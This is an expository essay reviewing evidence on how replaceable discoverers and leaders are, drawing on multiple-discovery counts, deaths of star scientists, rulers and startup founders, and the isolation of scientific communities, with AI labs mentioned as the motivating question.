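In the spring of 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom surveyed 1,947 academic mathematicians, physicists, chemists and biologists. Sixty-three percent said someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career, but only 1.2% said it had already happened on their current project. If the respondents were halfway through their projects on average, the chance over a whole project was about 2.5%. The two answers are compatible, since a scientist who completes 40 projects with a 2.5% risk each time has a 64% chance of being beaten at least once.

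Multiple discoveries can be counted almost completely in structural biology, the study of the three-dimensional shapes of proteins and similar molecules. Journals require researchers to upload each structure to the Protein Data Bank, which keeps it secret until publication, usually two to six months later. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, counted a race whenever a team uploaded its structure before a rival's structure of the same or a very similar protein came out. The losing team therefore could not have copied the winner's result. Between 1999 and 2017 they found 1,611 races, involving 3,279 of 67,297 projects, or 5%. Clancy, working from an earlier version of the study, gives the share of proteins with more than one independent discoverer as 2.9%. The share of projects is higher because every race involves at least two projects.

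Hill and Stein also asked 822 structural biologists how likely a rival was to beat them between submission and publication. Their average guess was 27%, but the rate in the data was 3%. At least in this field, then, scientists' worries about priority are a poor guide to how close their rivals are, though Merton took such worries as a sign that rivals were close behind.

Deryc Painter and co-authors studied technical words that were new to evolutionary medicine between 2007 and 2011 and that later papers went on using. Of these 3,488 words, 197 (5.6%) were introduced by more than one paper in the same year. Some of those papers had the same author, so Clancy thinks 2–3% is more plausible.

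Michaël Bikard searched the medical database PubMed for pairs of papers that other authors repeatedly cited side by side in the same brackets, as people do when they credit two teams with one finding. He found 10,927 pairs among 29.3 million papers, which would put the rate of multiple discovery at less than 0.04%.

Patents give the lowest estimate of how often multiple discovery happens. Until 2013 the United States awarded a patent to the first person to invent something, even if someone else had applied earlier. When two applicants claimed substantially the same invention, the patent office decided who was first in a proceeding called an interference. It decided 1,329 interferences between 1998 and 2014. Inventors filed about 6.3 million successful applications over the corresponding years, so even if all the interferences were real cases of multiple discovery, the rate was only 0.02%.

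These estimates differ by a factor of more than 200, largely because each method detects only some of the multiples. Bikard's method counts a pair of papers only if each has at least five citations and the full text is available for at least three papers that cite them together. If only a tenth of PubMed papers could ever have met those conditions, the rate among them would be about 0.4%. His method also misses any pair in which one team received nearly all the credit. A patent interference could arise only if both inventors applied for a patent, so an inventor who heard about a rival and gave up left no record.

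The protein count is probably too low as well. Many of the 67,297 projects were follow-ups to structures already solved, so they could not have been races to be first. In the 2020 version of their study, Hill and Stein also left out exact ties and races that ended less than two weeks apart, which are the most nearly simultaneous discoveries. They could not see teams that gave up before finishing. On the other hand, a protein has one correct structure and most teams use the same technique to find it, whereas economists who study the minimum wage can choose from so many methods and settings that two of them seldom write the same paper.

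### From a rate to a delay

A count of simultaneous discoveries covers only people who were working at the same time, while replaceability also depends on who would have come along later. Clancy uses a thought experiment to get from simultaneous discovery to replaceability. Suppose a scientist abandons a year-long project that had a 2.5% chance of someone else publishing the idea first. If everyone else carries on as before, there is still a 2.5% chance each year that one of them will publish it.

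The rediscovery rate is the yearly probability that someone else makes a discovery, given that nobody has made it yet. If the rate is a constant r, the probability that nobody has made the discovery after t years is (1 − r)ᵗ, and the average wait is 1/r years. This is also the expected number of years by which the actual discoverer sped up the discovery.

| Rediscovery rate | Nobody within 5 years | Nobody within 20 years | Average wait |
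|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% a year | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1,000 years |
| 2.5% a year | 0.88 | 0.60 | 40 years |
| 10% a year | 0.59 | 0.12 | 10 years |
| 50% a year | 0.03 | under 0.001 | 2 years |

At 2.5% a year, an idea that its discoverer gave up would more likely than not still be undiscovered 20 years later. Clancy thinks even this overstates how easily discoverers can be replaced, because research often takes longer than a year. If a project takes two years and the 2.5% chance applies to every two years instead of every year, the probability that nobody makes the discovery within 20 years rises to 0.78.

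Hill and Stein's figures support the opposite conclusion. Their 3% is the chance of losing to a rival between submission and publication, a period of only a few months. If it lasts four months, the yearly rate is nearly 9%, and the probability that a protein stays unsolved for 20 years is only 0.16. Hagstrom's 2.5% covers a whole project. Because the two figures cover different lengths of time, they imply very different delays even though they are nearly equal.

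The rate may also change over time. It may rise as instruments get cheaper and other scientists fill in the surrounding knowledge. If it starts at 2.5% and rises by 2.5 percentage points every year, the discovery becomes more likely than not within seven years, compared with 28 at a constant 2.5%. But the rate may also fall, because a field can move on to other questions without returning to an idea it missed.

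An average can also hide big differences between ideas. Suppose that 90% of ideas have a rediscovery rate of 0.5% a year and the other 10% have a rate of 20.5%. The average is still 2.5%, but 82% of ideas would be undiscovered after 20 years, compared with 60% if every idea had the average rate. Hardly any of the second group would remain undiscovered. To tell whether a particular person was replaceable, we need to know which kind of idea that person had.

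### Important ideas attract more teams

Problems that look important tend to attract more scientists. In a companion study, Hill and Stein predicted how many citations a protein's structure would receive, using only what researchers could have known before they began, such as whether the protein occurs in humans and how many papers already discussed it. Proteins with higher predicted citations attracted more teams. The most popular group of proteins in their data had almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical group.

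Other evidence supports this. Papers on proteins with more than one discoverer received 26 citations over the next five years, compared with 17 for the rest. Hagstrom found that more highly cited scientists were more likely to have lost a race, even after accounting for how many papers they had written. These two results are weaker than Hill and Stein's because the race itself might bring fame, whereas Hill and Stein made their predictions without looking at what happened later. In an extreme case, more than 150 teams were looking for a Covid-19 vaccine, as Bikard noted in INSEAD Knowledge's *Innovation Plucked from the Zeitgeist*.

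Clancy concludes that other people would have found most of the central ideas in science and technology fairly soon, but that most individual papers and patents might have had no replacement for decades. To illustrate, he supposes that important ideas have a rediscovery rate of 10% a year, which leaves only a 12% chance that nobody else finds a given idea within 20 years. He did not measure that rate, and no study has followed a sample of important ideas to see how long their replacements took to appear.

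The exception is an idea whose importance becomes obvious only afterwards. Few people work on it, so losing one of them may delay it by many years, and the delay matters because the idea turns out to be valuable. Much of the argument about AI depends on whether general-purpose language models were such an idea, and multiple discoveries in machine learning give some evidence of how many groups were pursuing them.

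Competition also changes how fast the eventual winner works. Teams in the most contested protein races uploaded their structures two months sooner than teams working on lower-priority proteins, but produced significantly worse work, according to Kellogg Insight (2025). If a rival disappeared, the remaining team might take a little longer and do a better job. The simple calculation misses this effect because it assumes that everyone else carries on as before.

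### When two discoveries are the same

Critics faulted Ogburn and Thomas for never making clear what counted as the same invention. A looser definition produces more multiples. Hill and Stein had a measure of similarity that few other fields have. They counted two proteins as the same if their sequences of amino acids, the units that make up a protein, were at least 50% similar, and their main results about the penalty for losing a race held up when they required 100%.

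In *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness*, Kim, Kojaku and Ahn (2025) found that many apparent multiple discoveries fail a closer check. They used citations among hundreds of thousands of physics papers to find 18,417 pairs from the same year that later researchers had used in nearly the same way. They then examined the 80 papers with more than 300 citations. In 34, the authors acknowledged that another team had independently found the same thing. Another 30 came from authors who had spread one finding over several papers, and the remaining 16 were not simultaneous discoveries. So fewer than half were evidence that someone else could have done the work, even though independent discovery should be especially common among famous papers.

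This also casts doubt on the collection that Li and colleagues built from citations. They began with papers that scored highly on the disruption index, which is high when later authors cite a paper without citing the older work it drew on. They then counted papers as multiples if they had displaced the same older work. But Kim and colleagues found that the index becomes unreliable when one multiple cites the other. In 1964 Peter Higgs and, independently, François Englert and Robert Brout explained how particles could have mass. Because Higgs cited Englert and Brout, his paper falls from the top 1.3% of scores to the bottom 0.1%. A search limited to high scores would therefore miss one of the clearest multiples in physics.

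The search can also include doubtful cases. Li and colleagues treat Rosalind Franklin and Raymond Gosling as independent discoverers of the double helix of DNA, alongside James Watson and Francis Crick. Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's X-ray results before they finished their model. The teams were not independent in the sense that matters here, because removing Franklin might have delayed Watson and Crick as well.

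Another of their examples is better evidence about when a discovery would have been made than about what form it would have taken. In 1936 Alonzo Church used a system for rewriting formulas to show that no general method can settle every question in logic, and Alan Turing soon reached the same result by imagining a simple machine. Mathematicians later proved that the two systems can compute the same things. Li and colleagues accept that Church's framework could have become the dominant one, and say that science would still have advanced. They may be right, but people might then have thought about computers quite differently for decades. Similarly, Bowler thinks that biology without Darwin would have taken another path for a long time, even though Wallace had the same central idea.

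### Rediscoverers who never start

Merton was right that publication stops people from making a discovery again. Researchers check whether somebody has already done the work, because journals and patent offices give little reward for repeating it. A count of simultaneous discoveries therefore leaves out everyone who would have started later, and estimates of how long the discovery would otherwise have been delayed depend most on those people.

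Patent records give some idea of how often inventions are rediscovered. Examiners reject applications for inventions that already exist, and they record which earlier patent was the reason. In a sample of 1.4 million American patents, examiners used about 14% as grounds for rejecting a new application over roughly the next decade. Many of those applicants narrowed their claims and tried again. Clancy estimates that at most 57% of such rejections were serious enough to end an application, so about 8% of patents had a real rediscovery, or 0.8% a year. He puts little weight on this figure because it leaves out inventors who searched the records and gave up, and includes people who copied a patent and hoped to get away with it.

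A change in American patent rules helps to distinguish inventors who unknowingly repeated others' work from those who copied it. From 2000 the patent office published most applications after 18 months, instead of waiting until it granted the patent. Sonja Lück and co-authors compared applicants just before and just after the change, and found that earlier publication led to 5–15% fewer later applications that overlapped with pending ones. Some inventors had evidently been repeating work because they could not see it. The reduction does not include inventors who would have begun many years later, and nobody has a good way to count them. Wars that cut scientists off from foreign journals come closer to testing what such inventors would have done.

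Fame biases counts of multiple discoveries in both directions. Historians search harder for rival claims to the telephone than to a minor improvement in a valve, which makes multiples look more common than they are. But the losing team may also be forgotten, which makes a multiple look like a singleton. In the protein races, a well-known laboratory that beat an unknown one received 65% of the two papers' citations, while an unknown laboratory that beat a well-known one received only 46%. Obscure discoverers may therefore be missing from lists even when they came first.

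### Replacements from the same community

Teams that make the same discovery have often read the same papers, trained under the same people and depended on the same funders. Merton's second condition for inevitability was that enough investigators pay attention to the problem, and a research community or a movement may be why they do. As with the AI labs, the whole community may therefore be hard to replace even if any one team in it is easy to replace.

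The discovery of the J/psi particle is an example. On 11 November 1974, Samuel Ting's team at Brookhaven in New York and Burton Richter's team at Stanford in California both announced that they had found it. If either team had not existed, the other would still have made the discovery at almost the same time. If neither had existed, the discovery would have had to wait for somebody outside the American laboratories. An Italian team saw the particle within days of hearing the news, by running its collider slightly above the energy it was designed for. The Italians had had the equipment for several years but had not searched at that energy.

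## What happens when a leading scientist, ruler or founder dies

Multiples show how close the nearest rival was to a discovery, but not what happens to a field or a country after a leading figure has gone. Economists have studied this by looking at deaths, because other departures often happen when things are already changing. Scientists retire from subjects that have run out of questions, and rulers lose power in bad years. *Leader Value Added* (Easterly and Pennings, 2020) found that when a country's growth was one percentage point lower, the chance of a change of leader that year was half a percentage point higher. The timing of a fatal heart attack or plane crash usually has nothing to do with the economy or the state of research. Such a death is a natural experiment, an event outside the researcher's control that changes one factor almost as if at random.

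Random timing is not quite enough, because other things may change in the same years. Researchers therefore also look at similar people or places that had no death, and compare the two changes. This is called difference-in-differences:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (unaffected after − unaffected before)

Suppose a subfield produces 20 papers a year before its leading scientist dies and 18 a year afterwards. Over the same period, similar subfields whose leaders are still alive fall from 20 papers a year to 16. The estimated effect of the death is (18 − 20) − (16 − 20) = +2 papers a year, even though the subfield shrank. This calculation assumes that, without the death, the subfield would have changed by the same amount as the similar ones. Researchers can't check that directly, but they can check whether the subfields followed similar trends before the death.

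### Scientists and their subfields

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010), in *Superstar Extinction*, followed the co-authors of 112 eminent scientists who died early and unexpectedly. The co-authors' output, adjusted for quality, fell by 5–8% and did not recover, so the scientists were evidently hard for their collaborators to replace. The study covered only co-authors, so it could not show whether anyone else took up the dead scientists' questions.

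*Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) looked at everyone working in a star scientist's subfields. It began with 12,935 elite life scientists, about 5% of the profession, chosen for their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of a national academy. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research. About half died after a long illness and 41% died suddenly, and the main results hold for both groups.

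Azoulay and his co-authors needed to define subfields without using citations or co-authorship, since a death might change both. They took each paper from a star's last five years on which the star was the last-named author, which in the life sciences means the head of the laboratory. For each one, they used a PubMed tool to find related papers, based on the words in titles and abstracts and on keywords that professional indexers assign. Each set of related papers counted as one subfield. The biologist Ira Herskowitz, who died in 2003, had 12 last-author papers in his final five years and therefore 12 subfields. One of them, about how yeast forms spores, contained 72 related papers.

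For comparison, they looked for papers with similar numbers of authors and citations, published in the same journal and year by living stars of about the same age. One match for the yeast paper was a study of the hepatitis C virus from the laboratory of Alan Perelson, who had finished his doctorate within a year of Herskowitz. They ended up with 3,076 subfields that had lost a star and 31,142 that had not. They left the stars' own papers out of the counts so that a subfield would not appear to shrink just because its star had stopped publishing.

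In both groups the number of papers peaked about two years before the death and then declined. A simple before-and-after comparison would have blamed the death for this decline, which was actually steeper in the subfields whose stars were still alive. The difference-in-differences estimates were:

| Authors | Share of papers before the death | Effect of the death |
|---|---|---|
| At least one past co-author of the star | 11% | −20.7% |
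| No past co-author of the star | 89% | +8.6% |
| Everyone | 100% | +5.2%, but imprecise |

The rise among outsiders outweighs the larger fall among collaborators because collaborators wrote only about 11% of the papers (0.11 × −20.7 + 0.89 × 8.6 ≈ +5.4, close to the separate estimate for everyone). The estimate for everyone is too imprecise to rule out no change. The fall among collaborators and the rise among outsiders both grew over time, and neither was visible before the death.

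Most of the additional papers came from scientists who had done little or no work in the subfield while the star was alive, not from the star's established competitors. These scientists worked on the subfield's central questions but drew on more recent research from elsewhere and mostly did not cite the star. Their papers were unusually likely to become highly cited. However, the papers did not overturn the subfield, as judged by a measure of how far new work displaces earlier work.

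Few of the stars held posts that would have let them block outsiders' grants or papers. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that award grants at the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, and only three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues think that outsiders stayed away because they did not want to challenge a dominant figure. They support this explanation with the finding that most of the new entry was in subfields that had lost an especially accomplished star.

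Entry also seemed weaker where the star's former collaborators sat on grant panels or received much of the funding, and where researchers in the subfield mostly worked with one another. This evidence is less secure. Although deaths come at random times, tight-knit subfields may differ from loose ones in many other ways, and several of the differences in entry were too small to distinguish from chance.

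Science as a whole did not clearly gain from the new work. The outsiders published no more in total than before, so their papers in the star's subfield replaced papers they would have written elsewhere. The results also do not mean that the stars had been bad for science, since they had made important discoveries earlier in their careers. The deaths most clearly changed who worked on a subject and which ideas they used. If this holds more widely, a leading scientist may be quite replaceable as a source of papers but still have a lot of influence over the form a field takes.

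This finding may not hold outside biomedical research, which consists of many small subfields that a newcomer can enter fairly cheaply. Azoulay and his co-authors expect insiders to take over more often where research requires expensive, specialised equipment. Training large AI models fits that description much better than studying yeast does.

### Rulers who died in office

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, used deaths in office to test whether national leaders affect economic growth. In their data, 105 leaders died in office between 1945 and 2000. Jones and Olken excluded 28 assassinations, because political or economic trouble might have provoked them. The other 77 deaths were from illness or accident, and they had enough data to study 57 of these. They compared average growth in the five years before each death with that in the five years after, leaving out the year of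 the death and adjusting for worldwide changes in growth.

Growth fell by an average of only 0.1 percentage points after a leader died. Leaders could still matter, because a successor may be better or worse. Jones and Olken therefore tested whether growth changed more than usual in either direction.

Their estimate starts from annual growth in these countries, which had a standard deviation of about 6 points and so a variance of 36. Averaging over five years reduces the variance to 36/5 = 7.2, and the difference between two such averages has twice that variance, 14.4. Even if leaders made no difference, growth would typically change by √14.4 ≈ 3.8 points from one five-year period to the next. Around the deaths, the variance of the change was 31% larger than 14.4, or about 18.9.

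Let q be the standard deviation of leaders' effects on growth. If a leader's quality is unrelated to the successor's, replacing one with the other adds 2q² to the variance. So 2q² = 18.9 − 14.4 = 4.5, and q = 1.5. A leader one standard deviation better than average therefore adds about 1.5 percentage points to annual growth. After ten years, the economy would be about 16% larger than under an average leader.

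The effect was concentrated in autocracies, where one standard deviation corresponded to about 2.1 points. It was especially strong where the autocrat faced no political parties or legislature. Jones and Olken detected no effect in democracies.

Two checks support the method. Growth before the deaths did not predict when they would happen, and when Jones and Olken pretended that each death had come five or six years earlier, they found no unusual changes in growth. But there were only 57 deaths, and if leaders made no difference, the simplest version of the test would still produce an increase in variance of 31% or more about 6% of the time. The evidence is stronger for autocrats, and for leaders who had held power for at least two years.

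The result for democracies also has more than one explanation. When a leader dies, a particular successor takes over, so the test measures only the difference between the two. If parties choose successors with similar abilities and policies, a death could leave growth unchanged even if democratic leaders have a large effect on it.

### Knowing that leaders matter without knowing which

Jones and Olken illustrate their findings with China, where growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% after his death in 1976. Deng Xiaoping took power in 1978 and moved the country towards markets, but these averages alone don't show how much of the improvement was due to him. Easterly and Pennings tried to measure individual leaders' contributions to growth, using the records of all leaders and not only those who died in office. Their method corrects for the possibility that a few good years were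 luck.

A simplified version leaves out lasting differences between countries. A leader's true effect on annual growth, m, is measured against an average leader, so it averages zero across leaders, with variance s². Each year's growth also contains noise with variance n². If the leader stays in office for T years, the average growth we observe, g, equals m plus noise with variance n²/T.

Suppose we estimate m by multiplying g by some number k. The expected squared error is then

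(1 − k)² · s² + k² · n²/T

The first term is the error from giving the leader too little credit for a real effect, and the second is the error from giving credit for luck. The total is smallest when

k = s² / (s² + n²/T)

This is the shrinkage factor, the share of unusual growth during a leader's tenure that we should attribute to the leader. With s = 1.5 points, n = 5 points and five years in office, the factor is 2.25 / (2.25 + 25/5) = 0.31. If growth was 3 points above normal during those five years, our best estimate is that the leader added 0.9 points.

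Even that estimate is very uncertain. Its error has a standard deviation of s√(1 − k), or about 1.25 points, so the 95% range for this leader runs from −1.5 to +3.4. To be confident that a leader with five years in office had helped at all, we would need growth almost 8 points above normal for the whole period.

| Years in office | Shrinkage factor | Growth above normal needed to rule out a zero effect |
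|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.31 | 7.9 points a year |
| 10 | 0.47 | 4.5 points a year |
| 20 | 0.64 | 2.7 points a year |
| 30 | 0.73 | 2.1 points a year |

Long rule is less helpful in practice than the table suggests. A country may grow quickly for reasons unrelated to its leader, such as its geography or institutions, so the full method also compares leaders with others in the same country. If one person has ruled for most of the available years, there are few others to compare with.

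Easterly and Pennings could distinguish a leader's effect on growth from zero for only 44 of the 646 leaders who served at least three years and had complete growth data. Seretse Khama of Botswana ranked first. Income per person grew by 9.6% a year under him, and they attribute about 3.3 points of that to Khama himself. Deng Xiaoping was not among the 44, partly because China's growth figures are very noisy and partly because the country also grew quickly under most of its other leaders. They acknowledge that their method may give too little credit to someone like Deng, whose reforms could have raised growth permanently and so also improved his successors' records.

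They also ran simulations in which they knew each leader's true effect. Judging leaders by their average growth produced a typical error of 3.2 points, more than twice the 1.5 points produced by assuming that every leader had no effect. The shrinkage method did only slightly better than that assumption, with an error of 1.3 points.

This is compatible with Jones and Olken's finding that leaders matter. Slightly larger swings in growth across 57 deaths are, taken together, evidence that leaders differ, but any one swing could easily be luck. A good record under one ruler also doesn't show who deserves the credit. Emílio Médici, the military president of Brazil in the early 1970s, is one of the 44, but people often credit the boom of those years to his finance minister, Delfim Netto.

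Evidence that founders or research movements make a difference on average would have the same limitation. It would be a reason to take seriously the claim that a particular group changed history, but it could not settle whether the group did. Because we observe only one history of that group, our estimate of its effect would depend heavily on what we assumed about such groups in general.

### Founders of young companies

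In *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), the economists Sascha Becker and Hans Hvide applied the same approach to the deaths of nearly 1,500 company founders in Norway. According to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*, they used tax records covering 73,000 firms that started between 1999 and 2015, and counted anyone who owned at least 10% of a firm at the outset as a founder. Small firms often closed after a founder's death. Larger ones were more likely to survive but grew much less, and their sales were about 60% lower on average than they would otherwise have been.

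*Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015), an earlier version with a smaller sample, covers only founders who owned more than half of their firm. Of the 16,127 such firms with at least one employee, 205 had a founder who died. These founders were older and wealthier than the rest, so Becker and Hvide matched each of the 205 firms with one that had started in the same year with similar characteristics and whose founder had lived. A founder's death reduced the firm's chance of survival by about 25% and doubled its chance of bankruptcy. Four or five years later, the affected firms were still not catching up.

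Suddenly losing any chief executive can disrupt a firm, even if the successor is just as able. To isolate the effect of losing a founder, Becker and Hvide compared the deaths of chief executives who had founded their firms with the deaths of those who had been hired. The effects were much larger for founders. They also checked whether failing businesses might have caused their founders' deaths, but the affected firms had been doing no worse than the others before the death.

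These results come mostly from very small businesses. In the earlier sample, the effect was still strong in firms with five to eight employees, but Becker and Hvide found none in the largest fifth of firms, those with more than eight. They suggest these firms may have differed too much from one another for an effect to show up. The later study did find large effects in its bigger startups, but few of those would have resembled a research company with hundreds of staff.

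Young companies struggle to replace early employees as well as founders. In *Early Joiners and Startup Performance*, Choi, Goldschlag and colleagues (2023) studied about 25,000 American startups in which a member of the first-year team died. Their records did not identify the founders of corporations, so they treated the three highest-paid people who were there from the start as the founders. The death of any other first-year employee reduced employment and revenue by about 6%, and the firm had not recovered ten years later. When someone who had joined in the second year died, the firm recovered within two or three years. Losing a founder did more damage than losing another early employee, mainly because the firm was more likely to close.

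Choi and colleagues think that the first employees hold much of a firm's unwritten knowledge about how to do its work. If so, some of the founder's apparent impact may be due to the team that formed around the founder. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026), a US Census Bureau study, found that employees were also more likely to leave after a founder's death, especially in older and larger startups. A firm whose founder dies can therefore lose other people who are hard to replace.

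*Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* reports that American startups became less likely to change after a founder died, particularly during a recession. The effect was weaker when the founder had long experience in the same industry. This is some evidence that founders influence what their companies do as well as how much they sell.

A planned replacement can have the opposite effect from a death. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) studied startups backed by venture capital. Those that replaced their founders did worse on average, but investors may be more likely to replace founders of companies that are already struggling. To account for this, Ewens and Marx used changes in 14 American states' laws on when employees may leave for a competitor. These changes affected how easily a startup could hire an outside executive, whether or not it was struggling.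 On this evidence, replacing the founder improved performance.

The two findings need not conflict. Investors can choose which founders to replace, take their time finding a successor and still draw on the founder's knowledge, none of which is possible when a founder dies. The large effects in Norway therefore do not show that no one else could have run the companies as well.

### What a death leaves in place

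A death removes the work a person would have done next but leaves the work already done. Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1859. If he had died in 1860, other biologists would still have had the book, and a study of his death might have found little effect. In Bowler's scenario, where Darwin drowns in 1832, biologists reach natural selection decades later than they actually did. When someone's main contribution was an early idea, an estimate based on their later death can greatly understate their counterfactual impact.

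Judging a founder's influence by what happens to the company after their death can also overstate it. When a founder dies, employees, lenders and customers have committed themselves to the company, and its collapse wastes some of what they put into it. If the founder had never started the company, they would have gone elsewhere, perhaps to a firm that made much the same product. The effect of the death is therefore a poor measure of what would have happened if the company had never existed, which is the comparison that matters in disputes about the founders of AI labs.

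None of these studies measured when a technology arrived, so estimating a date from their results requires further assumptions. A rough calculation with Azoulay's figures might assume that a subfield is ten years from some milestone and that progress is proportional to the number of papers. If the star's collaborators published 20.7% less and nobody took their place, total output would fall by about 2.3%, and the milestone would come nearly three months late. If total output instead rose by 5.2%, as in the study's central estimate, the milestone would come about six months early. The direction of the effect therefore depends on whether outsiders move in. Papers are also a crude measure of progress, since one good idea can advance a field more than a hundred ordinary papers.

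Competition makes it even harder to infer the effect on a technology from the effect on a company. If a firm's sales fall by 60% because its customers move to a rival, the technology may spread just as quickly as before. If the rival is in the comparison group, which is supposed to be unaffected by the death, its extra sales are a spillover that makes the damage look larger than it was. Among thousands of small Norwegian firms, few of the matches are likely to be direct competitors. But in an industry with a handful of companies, all hiring from the same pool of researchers, there might be no unaffected firm to compare with.

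The death of one person leaves the rest of the research community in place. The outsiders who entered a leading scientist's subfield after the scientist died already had training, laboratories and grants. When a government dismisses or expels many scientists at once, it may also remove the people who could have replaced them.

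## Communities expelled or cut off, and movements compared across places

In April 1933, a little over two months after Hitler came to power, the German government ordered universities to dismiss Jewish scientists and political opponents. By the end of 1934, more than one in eight academic physicists and chemists in Germany and almost one in five mathematicians had lost their posts. The University of Göttingen lost much of its mathematics department, until then one of the greatest in the world, while some other universities lost nobody.

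Waldinger's *Bombs, brains, and science* (2016) used these differences to compare science departments that lost many people with departments that lost few. It also compared departments by how much of their premises Allied bombing destroyed. Bomber crews could rarely hit a particular building, so which departments lost theirs was largely luck. When a department lost 10% of its scientists, its output fell by 0.2 standard deviations in the short run and stayed lower in the long run. A 10% loss of buildings reduced output by only 0.05 standard deviations, and the effect did not last.

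Some of the first loss occurred because smaller departments publish less. In another study of the dismissals, Waldinger found that the colleagues who stayed did not become less productive. The departments suffered because they could not find equally good replacements. Losing eminent scientists did the most damage, partly because they attract other good scientists.

The main threat to this comparison is that the departments with the most dismissals were not typical. Jewish scientists were especially numerous at some of the best universities, which might have followed a different path even without the dismissals. Germany's division into two states after the war also affected universities in ways unrelated to the 1933 dismissals.

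Buildings may matter more in fields that depend on costly equipment. The Max Planck Institute for Innovation and Competition's *What Do Lab Disasters Tell Us about the Importance of Physical Capital* (2021) describes a study of fires, floods and explosions at research institutions. Scientists who lost specialised equipment in these accidents published substantially less, and the reduction persisted.

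A department's loss also differs from the world's loss. Waldinger's figures show how hard it was for a university to replace its scientists, but much of the work those scientists would have done in Germany happened elsewhere. Richard Courant, for example, whom the Nazis forced out of Göttingen, built a leading mathematics institute in New York.

### Émigré chemists and American patents

In *German Jewish Émigrés and U.S. Invention*, Moser, Voena and Waldinger (2013) studied how the émigrés affected invention in the United States. They divided chemistry into 166 patent classes and compared the classes in which émigré chemists worked with those in which only other German chemists did. After 1933, patenting by American inventors rose by 31% in the émigrés' fields relative to the others. It stayed high into the 1950s, according to a National Bureau of Economic Research summary, *German-Jewish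 Émigrés and Innovation in the United States* (2014).

The émigrés might have gone into fields that were about to grow in America anyway. To address this, Moser and her co-authors used an instrument, something that changes exposure to a supposed cause and affects the outcome only through that cause. Their instrument was the set of fields in which dismissed chemists had worked before 1933. The Nazis did not base dismissals on the prospects of American industry, so these fields predict which fields émigrés would enter without reflecting what American firms wanted. This comparison also showed a substantial increase. It would still mislead if Jewish chemists had been more likely than other German chemists to choose young, fast-growing specialities.

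The increase came mainly from researchers new to the émigrés' fields. Inventors already working there did not become more productive. Some of the newcomers would probably have patented something else, as the outsiders who entered dead scientists' subfields would have written other papers. The 31% increase is therefore good evidence that a few exiles changed the direction of American chemistry, but weaker evidence that they increased total invention.

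### Science divided by the First World War

A war can divide a research community without removing anyone from it. From 1914, scientists in the Allied countries had little contact with those in Germany, Austria-Hungary and the other Central Powers. After the war, Allied scientists organised a boycott that kept Germans out of most international conferences until 1926.

Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, measured the break partly from the arrival stamps that Harvard's librarians put on each journal issue. Before the war, a German journal of analytical chemistry took about 26 days to reach Harvard. In 1917 it took about 500 days, and in 1919 still nearly 150. The delivery time for the British journal *Nature* rose from 10 days to 27.

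Iaria and colleagues then examined the references in 35,126 papers from 1905 to 1930, counting only citations to work from the previous five years. After 1914, the share of citations going to the other camp fell by 0.22 relative to the share going to the author's own country. They describe this as a decline of about 85%, because the other camp's share before the war was about 0.26.

That percentage overstates how far the other camp's share itself fell. When an author replaces a German citation with an American one, the gap between the two shares changes twice over. We can recover the shares from the reported gaps, since the three shares add up to 1. Before the war, the other camp's share was 0.35 below the home share, and the share of foreign countries in the author's own camp was 0.47 below it. If h is the home share,

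h + (h − 0.35) + (h − 0.47) = 1

so h is about 0.61. The same calculation for later periods gives these approximate figures:

| Where the cited work came from | Before the war | Average after 1914 | Lowest point, around 1919 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's own country | 61% | 70% | 78% |
| Other countries in the same camp | 14% | 16% | 14% |
| The other camp | 26% | 14% | 7% |

The break was still severe, with the other camp's share falling by nearly half on average and by about 70% at the worst point. Scientists continued to cite foreign work from before the war much as usual, which suggests that they mostly did not know about the newer research, rather than refusing to cite their enemies out of hostility.

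The two camps also began to work on different subjects. Iaria and colleagues compared papers using a program that recognises when titles concern similar subjects even if they share no words. Relative to papers from home, the most similar paper from the other camp became 0.47 standard deviations less similar. Excluding chemistry, the field most involved in weapons, hardly changed the result. The gap began to close in the 1920s but did not return to its prewar level until 1930.

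To see whether isolation reduced output, they compared fields that had relied on the other camp with fields that had not. Of American biochemists' citations to top research, 32% went to the other camp, mostly to Germany. For American biologists the figure was 6%. The estimates imply that after 1914 biochemists published about 0.15 fewer papers a year, or a third less, than they would have if they had fared like biologists. Scientists who had relied on the other camp also produced less research that led to Nobel Prize nominations and introduced fewer new scientific words that later appeared in patents.

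The war itself is the obvious rival explanation, since it took away students and drew professors into military work. The results held up when Iaria and colleagues allowed for each country's war deaths, left out chemists, and compared only scientists in the same field and camp. However, scientists who had relied on foreign research from their own camp also seemed to lose output, though less. The difference between the two groups' losses was not statistically significant at the 5% level in the main analysis, but it was clearer in some stricter versions. The relative output of scientists who had relied on the other camp never recovered, even though journals were arriving normally again by 1927. Isolation may have done lasting damage, or something else may have been holding these fields back.

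### Soviet and American mathematics

Soviet mathematicians were cut off for much longer. In 1936 newspapers attacked Nikolai Luzin, a Moscow professor, partly for publishing his best work abroad, and from then on his colleagues published almost entirely in Soviet journals and in Russian. The authorities opened letters to and from foreigners, and sometimes imprisoned people for unauthorised contact. *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians* (Borjas and Doran, 2012) compared what Soviet and American mathematicians worked on in the late 1980s, after half a century of this isolation.

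Americans published about three times as many mathematics papers as Soviets did. If both countries had divided their effort among fields in the same way, the ratio of Soviet to American papers would have been about 0.33 in every field. The actual ratio was 1.4 in integral equations, over four times as high, and 0.06 in statistics, less than a fifth as high.

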